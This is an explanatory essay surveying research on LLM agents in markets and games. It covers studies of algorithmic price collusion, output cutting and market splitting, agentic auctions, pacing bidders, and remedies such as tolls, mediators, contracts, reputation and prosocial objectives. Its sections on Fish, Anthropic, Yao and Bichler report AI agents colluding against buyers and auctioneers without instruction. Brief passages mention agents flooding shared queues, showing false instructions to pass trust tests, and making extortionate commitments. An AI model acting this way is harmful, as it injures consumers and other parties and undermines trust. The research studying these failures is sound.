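In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation by trial and error. Given enough time, they learned to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, then raising them again over several periods. Critics replied that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them.

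Language models come already trained, so the first objection no longer applies. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in the same simulated market. Two firms with a cost of 1 per unit sell slightly different products for 300 periods. Each firm's agent sees both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and writes notes for its next turn. The agents can't communicate, don't know the demand formula, and have instructions to maximise long-run profit. From the demand formula one can work out what is at stake in each period, with 100 potential customers:

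| Both firms charge | Price | Buyers' gains | Sellers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their cost | 1.00 | 117.6 | 0 | 117.6 |
| The one-shot equilibrium price | 1.47 | 71.5 | 44.6 | 116.1 |
| The price a monopolist would set | 1.92 | 32.7 | 67.5 | 100.2 |

The equilibrium loses about 1% of the best possible total welfare. Raising the price from the equilibrium level to the monopoly level costs buyers 38.8, of which sellers gain 22.9 and the remaining 15.9 is lost.

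Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 agents with two prompts, 21 times each. With the first, which repeated that agents should do nothing to undermine profitability, profits came close to the monopoly level and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, which stated that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the equilibrium and monopoly prices. In 2026 they repeated the runs using the first prompt with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72. Random demand, unequal products and pairing agents with different prompts did not bring prices down to the competitive level. Telling agents that early profits are worth more than late ones made almost no difference, though in theory impatience should weaken a cartel.

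Many of the agents' notes that mention price wars are about avoiding them, which suggests a motive. To test whether the notes affect prices, the researchers returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

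Agents also responded to one another, but weakly. With the first prompt, a price cut of 10 cents by one firm was followed in the next period by a cut of about 1 cent by the other, and roughly half of that carried over to each later period. The rival's cuts therefore add up to about a fifth of the original one. Close to the monopoly price, a small cut shifts profit from one firm to the other and hardly changes the total, so the rival would have to match the cut to take back the whole gain, and a response a fifth as large takes back about a fifth. On these averages, a brief, small price cut would be profitable, and the high prices would not be an equilibrium. The agents may react more sharply to large cuts than they do on average, but they may also be more cautious about price wars than they need to be.

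The same researchers tested a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two agents valued the item equally, so the one-shot equilibrium is for both to bid its full value and earn nothing. Each agent's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt mentioned the benefit of low bids, and 0.6% when it mentioned the benefit of high bids. Total welfare was the same in both cases because the item was worth the same to either agent, and the agents' profit came entirely from the auctioneer.

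Anthropic ran pricing games in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs each maximised their own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without one used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices are weak evidence by themselves, because sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when they compete fiercely. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far prices were above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

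### Cutting output together

Agents that choose quantities can reach a cartel outcome without discussing prices. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used agents built on Google's Gemini Pro in a game with the same payoffs as the duopoly above, except that the price is 15 − Q. Each agent produces 5 in equilibrium and 3.75 in a cartel. In their main example, both agents started at 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75. When the experimenters made one agent cheat by producing 5.625, its rival went back up to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the cheating agent cut its output to 2.5. Cooperation broke down near the end of the game.

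Yao and colleagues describe 3.75 each as the social optimum, which is correct if welfare includes only the two players, whose joint payoff rises from 50 to 56.25. If it also includes the people on the other side of the market, total welfare falls from 100 to 84.4, out of a possible 112.5.

In their second game, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each gets a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource, worth 1 to it, and is left with 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but is left with 0.9, and the resource's owner collects 0.2 instead of 1. The agents gain exactly what the owner loses, so the total is still 2.

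The sample prompt for the second game explains that lower bids benefit all the bidders, and advises the agent to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish exploitation. Agents told to consider only the current round played the equilibrium. Cooperation also failed in larger groups when agents saw only the total of everyone's actions, and between agents whose valuations differed too much. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model can carry out a cartel strategy than that it would choose one unprompted.

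Agents can also reach the same result by dividing up products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could each sell several products tended to split the market. Suppose the duopoly above had two such products and each firm sold a different one. Even without any agreement about prices, both products would sell at the monopoly price of 1/2, and total welfare would be 3/4 of the optimum.

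### How much depends on the deployment

The most serious challenge to these findings is that small changes in how a firm sets up its agent can reverse them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared two set-ups in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. In the first, as in the experiments of Fish and colleagues, an agent sets a price every period after reading all past prices, including its rival's. In the second, the agent sees a summary of its own results but not its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods, it sets the probabilities that a program uses to draw the actual prices.

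Buyers kept 15% of the gains from trade when two agents with the first set-up met, and 95% when both agents had the second. Total welfare was the same, because customers in this market buy the same amount at any price up to a ceiling, so someone who measured only the total would find no harm in either case. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, where high prices drive some customers away, the first set-up lost 12.9% of the equilibrium's welfare and the second lost 0.8%.

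Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agent output probabilities instead of a price. Hiding the rival's prices, or summarising the history, removed about half of the excess over the competitive price. But hiding prices is not a dependable safeguard. In a run that paired an agent that saw everything with one that couldn't see its rival's prices, the агent with less information learned from its own sales that high prices still worked. The market price averaged about 0.26 over the last 100 periods, against a ceiling of 0.36 and a competitive level of at most about 0.13. The fully informed agent kept returning to a high price, and the other kept selling just below it.

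Adding sellers did not always lower prices either. Four agents with the first set-up settled at the ceiling, while three went through repeated price wars and recoveries. Each of these mixed and larger markets ran only once, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

Prices and profits also depend on the opponent. One conventional algorithm that used its rival's prices priced a step or two below a language-model agent and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods the agent lowered its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Markets made up entirely of conventional learning programs mostly ended up competitive, but programs that learned only from their own profits typically took 600,000 periods, or nearly 70 years at one price change an hour.

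The kind of regret a program minimises also affects buyers. Ordinary no-regret learning still permits coarse correlated equilibria with high prices. A stricter standard, no swap regret, also requires that the program could not have done meaningfully better by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged the first. Programs that meet this standard reach correlated equilibria, which in this market leave each seller almost no profit.

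All of these experiments are simulations with a few sellers, constant costs and no new competitors. Fish and colleagues cite evidence that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but a firm can also raise its markup without collusion by predicting demand better. The experiments establish that agents can keep prices high without instructions to collude, but not how often this happens in real markets.

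### Auctions where rivals keep each other honest

AI agents can also compete for work. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers, and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality. An agent's value for the prompt is its expected reward minus the cost of answering.

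An agent that bids its full value earns nothing, so agents bid less, and the one with the highest value may lose. Suppose one agent values a prompt at 10 and bids 6.5 because its rivals rarely bid more than 6. If a rival that values the prompt at 8 bids 7, the rival wins and welfare is 8 instead of 10. The smoothness argument shows that equilibrium welfare is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum for any distribution of values.

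Trivedi and colleagues improve on this when the best agents are close competitors. Suppose that at least two agents always value the prompt at half of the expected optimum or more. The winning bid can't stay below that level, because one of the two would be losing and could gain by bidding slightly more. No agent bids above its own value, so the winner's value is at least half of the expected optimum too. The 63% guarantee then applies to the remaining half, which gives 0.5 + 0.63 × 0.5, or 82%. In general, if α is the share of the expected optimum that two agents always reach, the guarantee is

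(1 − 1/e) + α/e.

In practice there will be unusual prompts that only one agent can handle. The full bound therefore subtracts a penalty that depends on how often the competition fails and how many agents normally reach the level. If they reach 90% of the expected optimum at least 90% of the time, the guarantee stays at 63% with two such agents, rises to 74% with four, and reaches 84% with sixteen.

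To test the bound, Trivedi and colleagues used EmbedLLM, a collection of over 30,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, reasoning and question answering, with scored answers from 112 models. They kept the 110 models whose size they could determine. They estimated each model's chance of answering a prompt correctly from its record on similar prompts, then subtracted a cost proportional to its size. Bidders knew their own value and which of 20 groups the prompt belonged to, but not their rivals' values. The researchers then used a program to search for approximate equilibria, including one in which agents chose the replies worst for welfare among those that reduced their own payoff only slightly.

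| How the market assigns prompts | Share of optimal welfare | Share in the method's worst group |
|---|---|---|
| To a random model | 54% | 8% |
| To the best single model | 78% | 6% |
| To the best model for each group | 89% | 64% |
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96% |
| Auction, unfavourable equilibrium | 98.8% | 93% |

The bound guarantees 79.9% for this market. The auction does better than the fixed assignments because a specialist can outbid the usual leader on prompts where the leader is weak. Competition near the top reduces the welfare loss in the unfavourable equilibrium. The loss was 5.1% with one strong general model and three weaker niche models, and 0.8% with two general models and two niche ones.

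The 99% figure describes calculated equilibria, and no language model placed bids. In the auction tests by Fish and colleagues, language models given one of the prompts held their bids down together. Doing so would not necessarily reduce welfare in the study that produced the 99% figure, because if all agents lower their bids in proportion, the same agent still wins and only the platform loses revenue. That study counts the welfare of the agents and the platform. Its model assumes that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, which sets their gain to zero, so it can't show whether they would benefit from the competition. The model also assumes that the reward accurately measures quality, so an agent that had learned to earn high ratings for bad answers would win more auctions and raise measured welfare.

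### One multiplier for thousands of auctions

Advertisers already leave bidding to software, because each may take part in millions of auctions a day. A common shortcut, called pacing, is to estimate each advertising slot's value and multiply every estimate by the same number between 0 and 1 to get the bids. In *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026) study the game in which each bidder chooses this number to maximise its total profit from many simultaneous first-price auctions.

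Such a game may have no equilibrium unless bidders randomise, even with two bidders and two slots. Suppose Ann values each slot at 1, while Ben values only the second, at 0.8. If Ann's multiplier is zero, she gets the first slot for nothing, and Ben can win the second with a tiny bid. Ann then gains by raising her multiplier slightly and taking both. They keep outbidding each other for the second slot, but each time Ann raises her multiplier, she also pays more for the first, where she has no competition. Once she has to bid more than 0.5 to win both, she does better by dropping back to zero and keeping only the first slot. Ben then lowers his bid again, and the cycle restarts.

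Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game of this kind has such an equilibrium is NP-complete, although fast methods exist if either the number of bidders or the number of slots is fixed. When an equilibrium exists, it keeps at least 63% of the optimal welfare, the same floor as in the single auction. In the worst games even the best equilibrium keeps no more than that, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability, and steering the bidders towards a different equilibrium in those games would not raise welfare.

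That result assumes that bidders know each other's values, have no budget limits and maximise profit. Many automated bidders are instead instructed to maximise the value they win while keeping a minimum return on spending. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues cite earlier work in which equilibria among such bidders can lose half of the optimal welfare in first-price auctions, and slightly more when they compete with profit-maximisers. Here too, welfare includes only the advertisers and the seller of the slots, and leaves out the people who see the advertisements.

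## Changing the rules, the payoffs or the agents

A company that runs every agent in its own systems can give them any objectives it likes. A platform, such as a marketplace or a cloud provider, can't choose what other people's agents want, but it can set prices and rules. A developer whose agent deals with strangers controls only that agent. Each of them has different remedies available, and each remedy has its own requirements:

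| Who can apply it | Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of all the agents | Common reward | A measure of total welfare, and a way for each agent to learn its own effect on it |
| Operator of all the agents | Central control | Everyone's information in one place, and enough computation to use it |
| Platform | Toll or fine | A measure of the harm each action does, and the power to collect |
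| Platform | Mediator | Trust that the mediator will follow its published plan |
| Platform | Contract | Actions that others can verify, and payments that someone enforces |
| Platform | Reputation | Lasting identities and accurate records |
| Developer of one agent | Prosocial preferences | Enough other agents like it, or a way to recognise them |

### One operator, several objectives

An operator with full control of its agents may still face a social dilemma. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents with individually rational objectives can produce poor collective outcomes "even under unified governance". Departments tend to automate their work separately, so a company may end up with personnel, IT and finance agents that each serve their own department and compete for the same budget.

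The operator can instead reward every agent with the sum of all agents' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent then gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. The social optimum is an equilibrium of any game with this common reward, because no agent can raise a sum that is already as high as possible.

A common reward doesn't remove every bad equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the total payoff is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they choose differently. If both hunt hare and each is rewarded with the total, neither gains by switching alone, because the total would fall from 6 to 3. The common reward does make stag the better choice for a hunter who is more than 37.5% sure that the other will hunt stag, compared with 75% when each receives only their own payoff.

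Agents that learn by trial and error also have trouble learning from a common reward. If each agent's results vary randomly by about one point from round to round, the total for a group of 100 varies by about ten points. An agent then needs roughly a hundred times as many rounds to notice the effect of its own improvement as it would if it saw only its own results. Setting each agent's reward equal to its marginal contribution, as in the covering game, removes much of this noise without changing the equilibria.

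Under central control, the question of equilibrium doesn't arise because one program chooses every agent's action. But twenty agents with two actions each have about a million joint actions, and a coordinator built on a language model may not find the best one, as the token-budget tests by Paliskara and colleagues showed.

A coordinator also depends on what the departments report. Suppose personnel and finance both want the only open slot on a server, which is worth 5 to personnel and 8 to finance. If slots cost nothing, each department does best to call its job extremely urgent. The coordinator can prevent this by charging the winner whatever the loser said the slot was worth. Finance then wins and pays 5. Personnel could win by claiming 9, but it would pay 8 for something worth 5. The charge equals the loss the winner imposes on the other department, and a road toll works on the same principle.

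### Charging for harm

On Pigou's two roads, let the narrow road take 60xᵖ minutes when a share x of N drivers use it. One more car raises the delay there by 60pxᵖ⁻¹/N minutes for each of the xN cars already on the road, so it costs the other drivers 60pxᵖ minutes in all. If the toll equals this harm, measured in minutes, the full cost of taking the narrow road is

60xᵖ + 60pxᵖ = 60(1 + p)xᵖ.

Drivers stop switching when the other road's travel time plus the toll equals the wide road's 60 minutes, so (1 + p)xᵖ = 1. The average travel time is 60(1 − x) + 60xᵖ⁺¹, and setting its slope to zero gives the same condition, so the toll minimizes the average. The toll is worth 30 minutes in Pigou's own example, where p is 1, and 48 minutes when p is 4.

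The platform doesn't need to calculate the optimum, because it can charge drivers for the harm they cause at current traffic levels and let them adjust. Small errors in the toll add little travel time. With p = 1, a fixed toll of 20 or 40 minutes instead of 30 raises the average time from 45 minutes to 46.7. The same method works for Braess's network. With a toll worth 30 minutes on each narrow stretch, a driver who takes the shortcut pays twice, so nobody gains by taking it.

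Whether drivers benefit from the toll depends on how the revenue is used. Those on the narrow road spend 30 minutes and pay the equivalent of another 30, and those on the wide road spend 60 minutes, so nobody is better off than before the toll. The whole gain goes to the collector, who receives an average of 15 minutes' worth per driver. If the collector shares this out equally, every driver's total cost falls to the equivalent of 45 minutes. Setting the toll in money also requires converting time into money, and the rate may differ between drivers.

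In a stochastic game, the toll has to cover future harm too. In the pollution game where each tonne does lasting harm c to each of two countries, a toll of c per tonne makes each country emit 10 − 2c, as joint planning would. This toll is constant because a tonne does the same harm whatever the stock of pollution, but in a fishery the toll would have to change with the stock of fish. In the game of Rich and Poor, a fine of slightly more than 1 point per defection removes the bad equilibrium, because cooperation is then better for an agent with a Markov strategy whatever the other does, and nobody has to pay the fine.

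The same reasoning applies to the queue that Anthropic's agents flooded with requests. A small charge per request would give each agent a reason to send fewer, provided the system could tell which principal was behind each request.

### A mediator that acts for those who ask

The mediator behind a correlated equilibrium only gives advice, which doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. A more powerful kind of mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. It publishes its plan in advance:

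1. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both.
2. If only one delegates, it defects for that agent.
3. An agent that doesn't delegate chooses its own action as before.

Row's payoffs are then:

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the other agent delegates. Mutual delegation is therefore an equilibrium with a payoff of 2 each, without any payments between the agents. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent facing a defector gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. But an agent should delegate if it sees even a small chance that the other will.

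The agents must trust the mediator with their decisions. The plan is also fragile in large groups if the mediator defects for everybody whenever one agent refuses to delegate. If each agent fails to delegate 5% of the time, two agents both delegate in 90% of rounds, but sixteen agents all delegate in only 44%.

### Contracts that move payoffs

A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the agents. Suppose both sign an agreement that whoever cooperates receives M points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel. If only one does, the cooperator gets M and the defector gets 3 − M. Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − M, and better against a defector if M > 1, so any M above 1 is enough. With M = 1.5, the game becomes:

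| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Once the contract is in force, each agent cooperates regardless of what it expects the other to do. But if the contract needs both signatures and each agent expects the other to refuse, neither gains by signing, so the contract may never take effect.

Contracts can also reach outcomes that repetition and mediation can't. When Row's payoffs are ten times as large, patient agents who repeat the game can approach a total of only 26 out of a possible 30. If Row promises Column 5 points for cooperating, Row still prefers to defect but Column now prefers to cooperate, so they end up with 25 and 5, for a total of 30.

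The contract doesn't determine who gets the gains. In the original dilemma, an agent that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer could demand a further 0.9 for signing. The other would accept, because 1.1 is more than the 1 it gets without a contract. Welfare is 4 under both contracts, but the split is now 2.9 to 1.1.

### Six models and four kinds of mechanism

Four ways of sustaining cooperation were compared by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, using language models told to maximise their own points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games:

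- The prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices are equal, both sellers get that price. Otherwise the lower-priced seller gets its price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. Undercutting leads them down to $2.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money while the other decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, but a partner who keeps everything from a willing investor gets 20.
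- A public goods game with three players, in which contributions grow by half and everyone shares them equally.

Under repetition, the same players stayed together, with an 80% chance of another round, and saw a record of the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player met new partners every round and saw their records. In one version, these records covered only the partners' own recent games. In the other, players also saw records for their partners' past partners, for those players' past partners, and so on. For mediators and contracts, each player wrote a proposal, the players voted on all the proposals, and they then played under the winning one.

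The table below gives average payoffs as the share of the welfare gap that the players closed, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection, in which users repeatedly switch to models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
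| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partners' own games | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated in about half of its decisions, though less often in the public goods game. Selection made the outcome worse by driving out the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection improved the outcome, because models that cooperated under those rules earned more. This differs from the simulation by Willis and colleagues, where imitation favoured selfish programs in large anonymous groups. However, selection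 here chose only among six existing models, and a developer might build an agent specifically to exploit a mechanism.

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. In theory, a group can keep cooperating as partners change by following a norm called standing. Everyone starts in good standing, and a player loses it by defecting against partners who are all in good standing. Defecting against a partner in bad standing is a justified punishment, so the player keeps its standing. Players need the longer chain of records to apply the norm, because a partner's own record shows that it defected but not whether the defection was justified.

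The models did worse with the longer records. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation brought those partners little benefit. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long records badly.

Contracts worked well partly because the whole group needed only one good proposal. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Mediation did worse mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. But contracts confused the same two models in a stag hunt that the other mechanisms resolved. Contracts could also favour some agents over others. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, although this average varied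 widely between repetitions.

The researchers ran each combination only three times, so averages over many combinations are more reliable than any single score. Every payment and mediator in the experiment also worked exactly as promised, which real platforms would have to ensure.

### Which payoffs become equilibria

Tewolde and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers all four kinds of mechanism. If a combination of actions gives every player a higher payoff than some Nash equilibrium of the original game, mediation or contracts can achieve those payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition, and reputation with the full chain of records, can do the same if another round is likely enough.

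The proof uses a version of grim trigger for each mechanism, with the old equilibrium as the punishment. With mediators and contracts, the strategy also covers the proposals and the vote. Everybody proposes and approves the right contract, and plays the old equilibrium if a different contract wins the vote.

The theorem still holds for Nash equilibrium with limited records if they go back far enough. The experiment's settings were sufficient for the prisoner's dilemma. A defector gains 1 point immediately but loses 1 point in each of the next three rounds. Since each further round has an 80% chance of taking place, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, which is more than the gain.

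In all these modified games, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and refuse any contract. For the prisoner's dilemma, all four mechanisms therefore improve the price of stability but not the price of anarchy. Memory alone has the same effect. A compulsory toll or fine can remove the bad equilibrium. A platform that can't make its rules compulsory could at least enrol agents in the mediator or contract by default and let them opt out.

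### Identity, budgets and markets for agents

Most of these mechanisms rely on the platform being able to identify each agent. Otherwise, an agent can escape a bad reputation or unpaid fines by returning under a new name. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes building the necessary infrastructure, including credentials that other agents can verify, before agent markets develop without it. It describes these markets as "sandbox economies" that differ in how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. A less permeable boundary would contain a crash better but also limit what the agents can usefully trade.

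Tomašev and colleagues also suggest auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget. An ordinary auction gives a server slot to the highest bidder, and the size of a bid may reflect the user's wealth more than their need. Equal budgets reduce that distortion, but only if each person gets just one, since a user who can register ten agents as ten people has ten times the budget. The paper's other main idea, "mission economies", would direct agent markets towards collective goals that society has chosen. The market's rewards would have to be based on a measure of progress towards the goal, just as a toll has to be based on a measure of harm.

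### The argument for prosocial agents

A developer who controls one agent can't impose tolls or appoint a mediator, but can change the agent's objective. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that developers will have to do this because contracts always leave something out. Each prosocial agent in the paper maximises its own payoff plus λ times social welfare. Apt and Schäfer used the same formula, with α in place of λ, to define the selfishness level.

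Huang and colleagues start from the fact that a contract must apply the same rule in situations it can't tell apart, even when those situations call for different actions. They then assume that, under every available mechanism, there is some chance of a situation in which no socially optimal outcome is an equilibrium. Every mechanism therefore leaves a welfare gap, even at its best equilibrium.

The theorem depends almost entirely on this assumption, so the case for it matters more than the proof. Huang and colleagues give two conditions, each sufficient for the assumption to hold. One is that an agent can defect without leaving any evidence. Its payments under the contract are then the same whether it defects or not, so they can't deter it. The other is that the largest possible penalty is smaller than the gain from defecting. If an agent gains 1 point by defecting and can lose at most half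 a point, it will still defect. Neither condition holds if a platform can verify every relevant action and impose large enough fines.

The size of the gap also matters. To test the argument, Huang and colleagues split each action in a dilemma into a high-effort and a low-effort version, and let contracts depend on the action but not on the effort. Their formula can be applied to the prisoner's dilemma used here, with all payoffs multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions. If a contract forces both agents to cooperate, they are left with this game:

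| | Column makes a high effort | Column makes a low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Row makes a high effort** | 22, 22 | 19, 24 |
| **Row makes a low effort** | 24, 19 | 18, 18 |

Without a contract, both agents defect and get 20 in total. With the contract, the optimum is 22 each, but it is not an equilibrium because either agent gains 2 by slacking. The best reply to a slacker is high effort, so there are two equilibria in which one agent slacks and the other does not, each with a total of 43. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses high effort with probability 1/3, and the expected total is 40. The contract therefore closes most of the gap between 20 and the optimal total of 44 even in its worst equilibrium, and prosocial preferences can add at most a tenth to the total. Making the optimum an equilibrium requires a λ of at least 2, because slacking gains the agent 2 but reduces the group's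 total by only 1.

### Do prosocial preferences pay?

Huang and colleagues also prove that prosociality can benefit each agent. In any dilemma where each agent always does better for itself by defecting, every agent still gets more when all choose the best cooperative outcome than when all defect. They further prove that an efficient equilibrium among selfish agents remains an equilibrium if the agents become equally prosocial.

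The first of these results compares a world where everyone is prosocial with one where nobody is, but a single developer chooses only for its own agent, which may meet defectors. A moderate value of λ doesn't protect the agent from them. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating against a defector requires 3λ ≥ 1 + 2λ, or λ ≥ 1, which is also the threshold for cooperating against a cooperator. An agent that cares enough to cooperate with cooperators therefore also cooperates with defectors.

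Suppose a share p of agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and they meet at random. Cooperators average 2p points and defectors average 1 + 2p. Once p exceeds one half, cooperators do better than the 1 point everyone would get if all agents defected, but each could still gain a point by defecting. Users who compare results would therefore abandon prosocial agents, as they did in the simulation by Willis and colleagues.

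### How the prosocial agents did

The tests used five models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In one-shot games told as stories, Huang and colleagues instructed some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the total, and gave a third group no such instruction. For the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, the average share of games that ended exactly at the social optimum was:

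| | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to maximise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Agreement without enforcement | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Agreement enforced by code | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

Huang and colleagues report a cooperation gap of 60 percentage points for selfish agents under enforced contracts. This gap measures how often the agents missed the exact optimum, and many of the misses reduced payoffs only slightly. Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without any contract. In a stag hunt with hidden effort, selfish agents earned 87% of the prosocial payoff, although they reached the exact optimum in only 32% of those games.

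The middle column weakens the claim that agreements can't work without prosocial agents. Models with no instruction about whose payoff to maximise reached the optimum in nearly nine games out of ten once they had an agreement, and enforcing it did not improve the result. The wording of the prompts may be one reason, since the text after an unenforced agreement in a sample prompt tells the agent to honour its commitment. The near-perfect results in the right-hand column are unsurprising, because the researchers told both players to maximise the total and showed them the payoffs.

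A longer test extended GovSim, the shared-lake simulation. Five agents fished for up to 12 months in a lake that held at most 100 tons of fish. The remaining stock doubled each month, or in another version grew by a factor that varied unpredictably. With steady growth, the best possible total catch is about 600 tons. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons on average and made the fish stock last about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 tons.

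Contracts enforced by code did not increase the catch. Agents often set catch limits far too low, leaving fish that nobody later caught, and when a contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. The loss came from poor drafting, since a contract could have expressed the optimal rule, which with steady growth was a simple cap of 10 tons each.

Agents still broke the contract less often when they believed someone would enforce it. In a smaller test with Grok 4.1 Fast alone, which kept the contract the same and changed only this belief, violations fell from 27% to 4% in the one-shot games and from 85% to 51% at the lake.

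These results are most directly useful to an operator that writes every agent's instructions, because its agents interact only with each other. For a developer whose agent interacts with other people's agents, Huang and colleagues concede that a single defector can cause a collapse and profit from it.

### Recognising other cooperators

A developer can reduce the risk of exploitation by having the agent cooperate only with partners that pass a test. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code or instructions, which people can't do. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets 1 point, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. These payoffs determine how accurate the test has to be.

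Suppose the test is right with probability r about any partner, and a share p of agents use it while the rest always defect. An agent that uses the test then averages 1 + pr − (1 − p)(1 − r), and a defector averages 1 + 2p(1 − r). The test users do better if

p > (1 − r)/(2r − 1).

With a test that is right 90% of the time, conditional cooperators earn more than defectors once they make up more than 12.5% of the population. At 80% accuracy the threshold rises to a third, and at two thirds accuracy or below they never earn more. Because conditional cooperators earn less than defectors below the threshold, the first developers to adopt such an agent may need to arrange for their agents to meet one another more often than they would by chance.

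An agent could pass the test by showing a partner prosocial instructions and then running different ones, so somebody has to certify that the code it shows is the code it runs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and others, 2025) proposes mutual transparency and institutions that support trust for agents that can't otherwise rely on one another's promises. It also recommends research on training cooperative dispositions and on agents that learn to reward or sanction their peers. But it warns that binding commitments can support threats and extortion as well as cooperation. An agent that can prove it will carry out a threat, even at a loss to itself, may never have to do so, because the victim gives in first.

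Hammond and others treat collusion as a separate failure from miscoordination and conflict, and Tewolde and colleagues caution that cooperation between some agents can harm others. The danger from prosocial agents depends on whose payoffs their welfare term includes. Two sellers that each maximise the sum of their profits will choose the cartel price, and they can sustain it more easily if they can reliably recognise each other.
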